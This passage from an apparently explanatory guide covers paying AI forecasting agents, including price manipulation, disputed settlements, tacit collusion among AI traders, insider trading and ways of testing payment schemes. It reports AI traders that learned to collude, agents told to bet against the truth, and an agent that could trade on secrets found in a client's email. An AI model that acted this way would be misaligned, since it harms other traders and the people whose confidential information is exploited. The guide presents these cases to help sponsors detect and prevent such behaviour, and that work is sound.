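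All these methods also need specific options, because "extra care" could mean many treatments and a forecaster could still influence which one the doctors choose. Hudson's remedy is to split the options into two groups, choose the better group and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

### Checks for a sponsor

The sponsor should begin by listing what the forecasting system can do besides returning a number. A system that can only read documents cannot delay a software release, but one that can send messages, edit code or place orders might be able to, as might the operator's staff or its other agents. Removing these permissions is usually easier than designing a payment that makes them safe.

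The sponsor should then find out whether anyone acts on the forecasts, which it can do by withholding a random half of them and comparing how often the events happen in each half. If events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time when the forecast is hidden and 84% when people see it, the forecasts are probably affecting the outcomes. But detecting a 4-point difference takes about 800 unrelated questions in each half, so a sponsor with fewer will have to judge by asking who receives the forecasts and what they do with them.

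The sponsor can also build withholding into the payment by hiding a random 10% of forecasts, scoring only those and multiplying the payments by ten. The forecaster then earns nothing by influencing the outcome, as long as the hidden forecasts stay hidden. Its forecasts will describe what would happen if nobody saw them. This is useful to a hospital deciding who needs help but could mislead the bank's depositors.

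Finally, the sponsor should compare what the operator would gain by influencing the outcome with what doing so would cost. The gain is the difference between what the operator would receive under each outcome, multiplied by how much it could change the probability. Suppose an agent could make a late release 30 percentage points more likely, and its operator would lose a $2,000 fee if the release were late. Influencing the release would then cost the operator $600 on average. A forecasting payment of up to $100 would add a gain of at most $30, so the payment is safe. A holding of 10,000 contracts on a late release would add a gain of $3,000, so the sponsor would have to prohibit the holding or give the forecasting job to someone who does not work on the release.

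## Manipulated prices, disputed settlements and collusion

An operator can profit from a forecasting scheme without forecasting well or influencing the event. It can move the price, mislead other traders, sway the settlement, or benefit when rival AI traders all trade less aggressively. It can also trade on secret information, which makes the price more accurate but may break the law and reveal the information to others.

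### Paying to move a price

Suppose a drug company could raise money more easily if a market gave its drug a 70% chance of approval. The true chance is 50%, and an LMSR market with *b* = 100 correctly prices "yes" contracts at 50 cents. The company spends $51.10 on "yes" contracts, which raises the price to 70 cents, and it loses $8.70 on average. Anyone who knows the true chance can then spend $33.60 on "no" contracts, which moves the price back to 50 cents, and expect to earn $8.70.

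The manipulator loses money to the traders who correct the price. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader that cares about profit but also wants the price close to some target. Other traders allow for the push they expect, so a predictable push has no effect. The less sure they are of the manipulator's target, the more they can earn by researching the question, because the price will be wrong more often. This extra research can make prices more accurate on average than they would be without a manipulator, though Hanson accepts in *Rah Price Manipulators* (Overcoming Bias) that a particular push can still move the price.

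The model assumes that traders have unlimited budgets, pay no trading costs and know how badly the manipulator wants to move the price. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that real markets are nothing like this. The budget assumption matters most. If the informed traders in the example have just $10 between them, they can't bring the price below 63 cents. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) add that the more the public trusts a market's prices, the more a rich partisan gains by distorting them.

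Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether manipulation works. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders earned a bonus for misleading people who were watching the price. They tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested a more powerful manipulator. Eight traders received clues about whether a share would be worth 0 or 100. Without a manipulator, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all the clues, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. The correlation fell to 0.02 when the researchers added a manipulator who knew the share's value, held a third of the cash and earned money only by misleading observers.

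Each condition ran with only one group of traders, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the experiment shows what can happen when a manipulator is rich and does not care about trading losses. Standing offers to buy and sell stayed informative even when the prices of completed trades did not, so a sponsor should look at the whole order book.

Early field studies mostly found that manipulated prices recovered quickly, but the largest field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), found much slower recovery. It used 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose currency users could convert into charitable donations. The researchers raised the price by five points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by five points in another third, and left the rest alone.

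| Time since the push | Average price gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, even though bots that look for mispriced contracts did much of the trading on Manifold. Prices recovered further in markets with more traders and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders a separate estimate. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results.

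These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and no push cost more than $2. Small pushes also give other traders little reason to correct them. In the LMSR market above, correcting a 20-point push earns $8.70 on average, but correcting a five-point push earns 50 cents. Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore strongest for large pushes in markets with well-funded traders. It is weakest for small pushes in markets with little trading, which is the kind a sponsor with an unusual question is likely to have.

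AI forecasters could help by making research cheaper, but they can also spread the distortion. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the market price, it moved its forecasts about halfway towards it, so if someone manipulated the price, a model like that would shift its forecast by about half as much. AI forecasters can also manipulate prices themselves. When Begin and colleagues told half of the ten agents in a market to bet against the truth, the market was right only 59% of the time.

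A sponsor should be suspicious when a price moves without news, on orders from a few accounts, and away from the forecasts that models made before they were given the price. In an LMSR market, the sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*. At *b* = 1,000, the company's push would cost it $87 on average, but the sponsor's largest possible loss would rise from $69 to $693. Using the average price over a week costs nothing and reduces the effect of brief pushes, but the average is slower to reflect real news.

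### Bluffing and waiting

In an LMSR market, a forecaster that can choose when to trade, or trade again later, may do better by hiding what it knows.

Suppose a regulator will approve a drug only if two separate trials both succeed, and each trial has a 50% chance of success. Forecaster A knows the result of the first trial, and forecaster B knows the result of the second. The price starts at 25 cents and can range from 1 to 99 cents. The table compares this case with one in which the price starts at 50 cents and each forecaster has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

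| Average profit at *b* = 100 | Trading first | Trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 70% accurate clue | $8.20 | $6.90 |
| Each knows one trial result | $21.10 | $34.20 |

When two forecasters hold clues about the same thing, the clues overlap, and the second is worth less once the first is in the price, so each forecaster wants to trade immediately. The trial results are worth more together, because a success in one trial doesn't settle the question until the other result is known, so each forecaster would rather wait for the other to trade. Yiling Chen, Stanko Dimitrov, Rahul Sami and colleagues proved in 2010 that trading honestly and immediately is the best strategy when clues overlap but not, in general, when they are worth more together.

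A can also bluff. Suppose its trial failed, so approval is impossible. A buys "yes" contracts anyway and raises the price to 50 cents, a trade that is certain to lose $40.50. If B's trial succeeded, B concludes that both trials did and raises the price to 99 cents. A then pushes it down to 1 cent and gains $459.50. B's trial succeeds half the time, so the bluff nets $189 on average, compared with $28 for an honest trade. B will not fall for this often. But once B stops trusting A's purchases, the market price also reflects less of the information in A's honest ones.

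A sponsor should look for accounts that reverse their positions soon after others follow them, and for a rush of trades just before the market closes. It can prevent both tactics by collecting one sealed report from each forecaster, as a wagering mechanism does, but then forecasters cannot combine their evidence. If both trials succeeded, A and B would each report 50%, although together they know enough to be certain that the regulator will approve the drug.

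Dimitrov and Sami suggested shrinking the payments for later trades. In the example, the sponsor would have to cut later profits by nearly 60% to make a forecaster whose trial had succeeded prefer to trade first. A cut that large would also discourage forecasters from reporting real news that arrived late.

### Moving the number that decides the bet

Some contracts settle on a price that traders can move. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of the window than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up, and may gain more on the contract than it loses on the Bitcoin.

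*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found strong signs of such manipulation after the contract launched in February 2026. Net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window, and part of the resulting price change reversed within another ten seconds. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late orders, a side whose market price implied a chance of 90% or more lost 34% of the time when those orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

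In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price, and soon set the averaging period at the final 60 seconds. Pushing Bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The researchers identified 921 suspect accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. In an equal period afterwards, those accounts made only $8,000. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked them for their earlier profits. Late orders against the favourite also no longer won unusually often, which is better evidence that the change worked.

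Averaging the price has little downside here, though the contract no longer pays on Bitcoin's exact closing price. A longer contract also helps. Late orders rose by only about 7% on Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract. An operator that trains a forecaster on contracts like these should check for late price changes that quickly reverse, or the model may learn to predict manipulation.

### Letting token holders decide what happened

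Many settlements depend on someone's judgement. Kalshi makes these decisions itself, while Polymarket leaves disputed ones to UMA, a service with its own cryptocurrency. To settle a market, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a period of two hours to two days, and people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote on the outcome. Those with more tokens get more votes, and those who vote for the losing answer pay a penalty.

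UMA's designers intended the tokens needed to win a vote to cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. But an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the true cost is only the value they lose, plus any penalties. An attack pays if:

contracts held × (1 − price paid) > fall in the value of the tokens + penalties

Suppose the tokens usually used to vote are worth $40 million and an attacker needs 65% of them. The attacker buys $26 million worth and sells them after the vote for 20% less, losing $5.2 million. If the attacker also held 10 million contracts bought at 5 cents each, the false result would earn $9.5 million on them. The attack would make a net profit of $4.3 million, even though the tokens cost $26 million and the contracts pay only $10 million.

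An attacker that already owns many tokens needs to buy fewer to control a vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that UMA's five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, which is enough to pass a result. It adds that the penalty encourages people to vote with the expected majority, whether or not it is right. A large holder that votes early and visibly can therefore lead others to vote the same way. If an attack lowers the token's price, buying enough tokens for the next one costs less.

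In March 2025, a single participant used 25% of the voting power to push through a questionable settlement of a $7 million contract, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. A larger dispute in 2026 came from unclear rules. A contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May drew more than $60 million in trading. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket said that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price of "yes" fell below 1 cent while UMA's holders voted. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* notes that the contract's wording referred to the date of the sale, not the date of its announcement. A forecaster that had correctly predicted the sale could have lost nearly all its stake.

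Voters often have money on the result. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a stake in the bet. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few losing traders. One voter who bets on disputed contracts argued that people without a stake spend five minutes at most on research. That may be true, but a stake also gives voters a reason to ignore research that contradicts their bet.

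A central judge is harder to buy, but its rulings can still disappoint forecasters. When the Iranian leader Ali Khamenei died in the February 2026 strikes, Kalshi had a $54 million market on whether he would leave power. It paid only partial refunds, citing laws against contracts that let traders profit from assassinations (Davidson, 2026, *Prediction Markets Under The Microscope*).

Unreliable settlement also distorts honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event is 95% likely but expects the judge to get the answer wrong 5% of the time, its best report is 90.5%.

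For a private scheme, a sponsor can appoint a judge with no position in the bets and pay a fee for each decision. The rules should name the source that decides the question and say what happens if confirmation comes late. The sponsor should also ensure that the judge would lose more by making a false ruling than any operator could gain from it. On a public exchange, a sponsor should be wary if the price moves sharply against the published evidence after a dispute begins, or if a few accounts dominate the vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests having language models handle the cases between simple data checks and human judgement. This would be faster and cheaper, but if the judge and the forecasters run the same model, they may make the same mistake and agree on the wrong answer.

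### Collusion without an agreement

AI traders can collude without being told to. Suppose two of them know that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 70. The price rises by a cent for every ten contracts they buy, and both pay the final price.

| | Contracts each trader buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 67 | 63.3 cents | $4.44 |
| Both hold back | 50 | 60 cents | $5.00 |

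Both traders earn more if they hold back, but the price ends up further from the contract's true value. This restraint is hard to sustain because if one trader buys 50 contracts, the other can earn $5.63 by buying 75.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders trained by reinforcement learning. The traders could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in competition. The researchers found two ways this can happen.

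**Punishment.** Each trader holds back as long as the price stays at the level expected when everyone holds back. If the price rises further, the others buy more aggressively for a while. In the example, a trader that buys 75 contracts gains 63 cents once and then loses 56 cents in each round of punishment. This works only when traders can tell why the price moved. If other people's random orders often move it by several cents, traders can't tell that a rival caused a 2.5-cent rise. Dou and colleagues found this kind of collusion when there was little random trading and many investors did not respond to information about the asset's value.

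**Shared learning errors.** An AI trader may try buying aggressively, lose money a few times through bad luck, and stop before learning that the strategy is profitable on average. If every trader makes this mistake, they all trade timidly and earn more than if they all traded aggressively, even though none threatens to punish the others for competing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this can happen even in markets with efficient prices.

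Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. This may matter in court, but whatever the behaviour is called, it leaves the sponsor with a price that reflects less of what the traders know.

The simulated traders were simple programs that learned as they traded, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it trades. Punishment strategies may therefore take longer to develop among language models. Shared errors seem a greater risk than collusion, because many operators use the same few models.

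A sponsor can check whether prices move too little after news. If events priced at 60 cents after good news happen 70% of the time, forecasters may be holding back, though they may also be cautious or short of money. To find out, the sponsor can ask forecasters to report a probability with each trade. A forecaster that reports 70% but stops buying at 60 cents is keeping some of its information out of the price. Paying for the reported probabilities removes the reward for holding back, but the sponsor has to fund those payments. The sponsor could also bring in a trader that uses a different, separately trained model, which would cost less, but that trader might learn to hold back too.

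### Trading on secrets

One Polymarket account placed its first bet on US strikes against Iran 71 minutes before news of the February 2026 attack became public, when the market price implied a 17% chance. Davidson reports that the account made more than $553,000. The analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged six new accounts that together made about $1 million on the timing of the attack. Good timing does not prove that the traders had inside information, since many people were betting on a strike and some were bound to get the day right. In a separate case in April, however, US authorities accused a soldier of using classified information to trade on the operation to capture Venezuela's former president, as National Law Review's *Insider Predicting?* describes.

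Insiders can make a market more accurate. If their purchases had raised the price of a contract on a strike from 17 cents to 40, the market's squared error would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.36. But the Iranian government could have seen the higher price and prepared for an attack. A sponsor that wants accurate forecasts may see insider trading as a success, even though it harms the people whose secret it was.

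Insiders can also drive away the traders they profit from. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trades moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. Market makers still earned twice as much per contract in the single-name markets, because other traders bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly settled "no". Those traders' losses covered what market makers lost to insiders, but market makers could not count on such losses in a market among a few skilled AI forecasters.

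US law allows some trading on better information, but Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) prohibits deception, including trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. In March 2026, CFTC staff told exchanges that the rule covers event contracts and that exchanges should not list contracts that are easy to manipulate. The staff singled out contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group. *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (de Silva, 2026) disputes how far the rule reaches. Exchanges can also discipline traders under their own rules, which sometimes prohibit more than federal law does, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026).

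An AI agent that reads a client's email could trade on a secret it finds there without being told to. The operator should keep agents that handle confidential documents away from trading accounts, and log what each trading agent reads. Keeping them separate makes the forecasts less accurate on the questions where those documents would have helped most. The operator has reason to check the logs when new accounts place large one-sided orders shortly before an announcement.

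A company forecasting its own product launch, by contrast, wants to hear from the employees and AI agents that know the most. It can collect their forecasts privately and pay them by score, so no public price reveals the answer. It then has to limit who sees the results.

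## Testing whether a scheme pays for skill

A few months of payouts rarely show whether a scheme rewards good forecasting. Before committing money, a sponsor can test whether a stake improves the forecasts and how the payment rule handles simulated cheats. Once real money is involved, the sponsor can watch for signs of trouble.

### The same forecaster with and without a stake

To measure the effect of a stake, the sponsor puts every question to the same forecaster twice, once with a stake and once without, and compares the Brier scores. The model version, search results, instructions and feedback must be the same both times, and the forecaster must state a probability each time. The sponsor should also fix the number of questions in advance. If it checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, a stake with no effect will appear to work about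 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Failed runs can bias the comparison. Todasco planned to use Kimi K2 Thinking in the pilot with imaginary coins, but the model never completed a betting run, so Todasco replaced it in both conditions. That kept the comparison fair, although the result covers only models that could handle the betting task. A sponsor that dropped only the failed staked runs could make stakes look better than they are, because models may fail more often on hard questions. The sponsor could instead score each missing forecast as 50%.

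This test shows what happens when a model is told about money. Testing whether a stake makes an operator work harder is more difficult, because an operator cannot research a question again as if it had never seen it. The sponsor can instead pair similar operators and, for each question, randomly give one a stake and the other a flat fee. Each operator then has a stake on about half the questions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. However, an operator that improves its system for the staked questions will probably use the improved system on the others too, which would hide some of the stake's benefit.

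Testing on archived questions can save months of waiting, but only if the search results are archived too. After 60 questions had settled, Tao and colleagues repeated their original searches, asking the search services for only pages from before the forecast date. The results still effectively revealed the outcome for 60% of the questions with one service and 92% with another. With the first service's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score improved from 0.224 to 0.137. Such leaks improve forecasts with or without a stake, and leave little error for a stake to reduce.

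### How many questions the test needs

For each question, the sponsor subtracts the staked forecast's Brier score from the unstaked one's. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these differences and *d* the smallest average improvement worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the sponsor needs:

number of questions = [(1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*]²

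If *s* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.01, the answer is 42², or about 1,760 questions. A forecaster who removed a ten-point error from every forecast would improve by 0.01, since 0.1² is 0.01.

Testing both versions on the same questions takes far fewer questions. As *ForecastBench* (2024) explains, forecasters tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation. If each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the sponsor gave the two versions different questions, it would need about 9,800 for each.

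Related questions add less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of five about the same event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the sponsor needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many questions as it would if they were independent. The same calculation gives the effective number of forecasters when their errors are correlated.

| Smallest improvement to detect | Unrelated questions | Questions in related groups of five |
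|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 441 | 794 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 3,175 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 12,701 |

*ForecastBench* treats its questions as unrelated and acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in the differences between models. A sponsor can avoid the problem by using one question per event, as Tao and colleagues did when they collected 150 questions in a two-week batch. At that rate, collecting 1,760 questions would take about five and a half months.

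Running each version several times can reduce the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing language models that accounts for several answers per question. A standard deviation of 0.15 is a variance of 0.0225, and if 0.0125 of that came from randomness in the model's answers, averaging scores over five runs of each version would reduce the number to about 980.

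The value of *s* depends on how much the stake changes the forecasts, so the sponsor should estimate it from a small pilot. For events with even odds, *s* roughly equals the gap between the staked and unstaked forecasts, so 0.15 corresponds to a gap of 15 points. If the stake moves forecasts by only five points, *s* falls to 0.05. Even if every staked forecast were exactly right, the improvement would then be only 0.0025, and detecting it would take about 3,100 questions.

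### Why profit is a noisier measure

Tao and colleagues measured accuracy and profit on the same forecasts. All the models had significantly worse Brier scores than the market. The researchers then simulated betting $1 whenever a model's forecast differed clearly from the market price and holding the bet until settlement. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 5.7 cents per dollar over 231 bets, with a 95% interval from a loss of 28.7 cents to a gain of 19.1 cents. That interval is too wide to tell whether the model would make or lose money over time, even though its Brier score was clearly worse than the market's. Narrowing the interval to 5 cents either way would take about 5,300 bets.

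Cheap contracts cause some of this noise. $1 spent on 5-cent contracts returns either $20 or nothing, and at fair prices the variance of that return is 19 times the variance for $1 spent on 50-cent contracts. Tao and colleagues excluded contracts below 5 cents because a single 1-cent contract could have decided the total.

Uneven stakes add more noise to profit. Suppose a forecaster makes 90 bets of $10 and ten bets of $200 at similar odds. The ten large bets dominate the result, so its return is about as uncertain as if it had made 21 equal bets. Profit also comes from fewer questions than the score does, because a forecaster makes no bet when it agrees with the price. Profit need not be noisier than the score if a forecaster bets the same amount at similar prices on every question, but few forecasters trade that way.

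### Foresight Arena

Prediction Arena judges AI agents by their trading profits. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents instead state probabilities for live Polymarket questions. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions. Each agent submits a coded version of its forecasts before the deadline, which it cannot change later, and reveals the forecasts afterward, so agents cannot copy one another. Programs on a public blockchain record and score the forecasts.

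Each agent receives a Brier score and an Alpha Score. The Alpha Score is the score gap described earlier, using the midpoint between the buying and selling prices at the deadline as the market price. When that midpoint is 60 cents and an agent reports 80%, its Alpha Score is +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it does not.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average Alpha Score of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, or 50 rounds. Detecting a score of 0.01 takes 1,392 forecasts, and 0.005 takes 5,567. They assume the same standard deviation as in the earlier table, 0.15, but their figures are lower because they test only whether an agent beats the market, not whether it does better or worse.

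The calculation assumes that agents typically disagree with the price by 15 points, however small their advantage. An agent that disagrees by ten points and is exactly right also has an average Alpha Score of 0.01, but detecting its advantage would take only about 620 forecasts. Skill can therefore be detected sooner in an agent that makes small, accurate corrections than in one that makes large corrections, some of them in the wrong direction.

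Foresight Arena has not yet shown which models can beat the market. The leaderboard in the paper comes from a simulation that uses real models' names as labels, so it is not evidence about those models. The best evidence so far comes from a related experiment in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 settled Polymarket questions, without web search, and organised it in five ways, none of which beat the market.

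The average Alpha Score ranged from −0.001, when the model worked through three stages in sequence, to −0.028, when three copies exchanged forecasts until they agreed. The standard errors were between 0.011 and 0.015, so even the best arrangement's true score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.025 to +0.023. The model had past prices but no recent news, so it had little information to add to the market price, and it might have done better with search.

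The forecasts cost between 10 and 36 cents per question, so asking the model 1,760 questions, each with and without a stake, would cost about $350 to $1,270. Testing a stake described in a prompt is therefore cheap, and the main constraint is the time needed to collect questions and their search results.

### What a trader without skill would have earned

A sponsor that judges forecasters by profit needs to know what simple strategies would have earned on the same events. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and bet up to $100 of imaginary money on each. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. The Brier scores below cover three outcomes (win, draw or loss), so they run from 0 to 2.

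| | Brier score | Amount staked | Bets against the favourite | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | $1,519 | 58% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | $1,471 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | $8,660 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.471 | $6,305 | 5% | +10.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.469 | – | – | – |
| $100 on every favourite | – | $10,400 | 0% | +10.0% |

Claude and Grok were equally accurate, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. Claude often bet on outsiders and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok almost always backed the favourite, and in this tournament favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok's return was close to that of a bettor who backed every favourite without forecasting.

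Investors face the same problem with shares. *Beta* measures how much a portfolio moves with the market. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common styles such as growth stocks. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used this distinction to test six small and mid-sized language models. The models picked stocks once a week from 56 large US companies in simulated replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026.

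The table compares the models with three simple portfolios. The first row gives the range of the six models' average returns when Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 falling market | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
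| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

Every model beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, but this doesn't necessarily show skill, because the models held less than half their money in shares on average. A portfolio with half its money in cash would have lost only about 9%.

To test how well the models picked shares, Wang also kept each portfolio's weights and repeatedly replaced its shares with random ones from the same industries. On average, the models' returns ranked at the 48th percentile of these random portfolios, compared with the 50th expected of a trader with no skill.

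None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence, because a run lasts about a year and its alpha would have to be roughly 14% to be significant. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Wang did not test the strongest models, agents with private data, or shares in small companies, and the results could differ in those cases.

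In a prediction market, the comparison strategies could include buying every favourite, buying "no" on every question, and betting the same amounts as the forecaster on random sides of the contracts it traded. A forecaster that earns no more than these strategies has not shown skill, even if it made money.

### Attacking the scheme before launch

Before opening a scheme, the sponsor should test simulated attackers on the software that will calculate the real payments. Every market price in the simulation should equal the true probability. Nobody then has an advantage, so any attacker with a positive average payout has found a flaw.

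Suppose the rule pays $100 times the score gap, collects losses in full and combines the results of all accounts run by the same operator. The last column shows what each attacker would earn under a worse rule.

| Attacker | Payout under the sound rule | Payout under a flawed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a price of 70 cents | $0 every time | $79 on average from a plain Brier payment |
| Reports 90% when the price is 70 cents | −$4 on average | +$5.60 on average if it can refuse to pay losses |
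| Doubles its stake after each loss | $0 if it reports the market price | +$29 on average from a 20% share of trading profit |
| Enters two accounts that report 40% and 60% when the price is 50 cents | −$2 every time | +$9 every time if only the winning account settles |

The exaggerator gains $8 when the event happens and loses $32 when it does not. It has a 15% chance of being ahead after ten unrelated questions and about a 1% chance after 100. The sponsor should therefore simulate contests of the same length as the real one, since a rule that works over 100 questions can still reward exaggeration over ten.

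**The doubler** trades with the sponsor's money. It bets $10 at even odds, doubles its stake after each loss and returns to $10 after a win. With $630, it can lose five bets in a row and still recover, but a sixth straight loss loses the whole $630. It has a 73% chance of winning 20 times before that happens, which would make a $200 profit and earn it a $40 fee. The bets earn nothing on average before trading costs, so the sponsor would be paying for a record that required no forecasting. The fund manager who fakes skill with fair bets that usually win uses a similar method.

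**The operator with opposed accounts** loses money under the sound rule because errors in opposite directions do not cancel in a squared score. It can still profit outside the scheme by advertising its best account. Suppose it enters 20 agents that each report 15 points above or below the price at random. After 35 questions, the best agent would typically have an average Alpha Score of about +0.025, which looks like skill. After 350 questions, the best average would be about −0.008. Foresight Arena lets anyone register an agent, so a buyer should ask for a long record.

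The sponsor should also include in the test an honest forecaster with a known advantage. If the price is 50 cents and the forecaster correctly reports 60%, it should earn $1 per question on average. A rule that stops every attacker but takes this dollar back through fees would drive away the skilled forecasters the sponsor wants.

Wang's experiment shows why planting known cheats is worthwhile. The benchmark had a check to make sure agents couldn't see future information. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check missed 12 because it tested days when the agents did not trade. After Wang moved the tests to days when they did, the check caught all 48.

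### Signs to watch for once money is at stake

Overly extreme forecasts can come from the model or from the operator's incentives, so the sponsor should keep each model's raw output as well as the operator's final report. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 football game for news of the upcoming game. If the raw output is already extreme, the model needs better evidence or calibration. If only the final report is extreme, the sponsor should check whether the scheme rewards exaggeration.

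Stakes also need to be compared with a baseline. When Lee and colleagues fixed every slot-machine bet at $10, the share of the balance at stake still rose by an average of 10% after a loss, because the balance had shrunk. An alarm should therefore respond only to increases larger than a fixed stake would produce.

| Sign | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme reports that are often wrong | A prize for coming first, losses that nobody collects, or an overconfident model | Compare the reports with the raw output. If the operator added the exaggeration, pay by score and collect losses in advance |
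| Many forecasters wrong on the same questions | Shared models or evidence, or copying | Weight the group by its effective number of forecasters, then vary the models and search services |
| Stakes rising after losses | A model that resets its own stake | Have separate software set each stake as a share of the current balance |
| Profit without a better score than the market | Backing favourites in a good season, a few lucky large bets, or reselling contracts before settlement | Pay for the score gap instead of profit |
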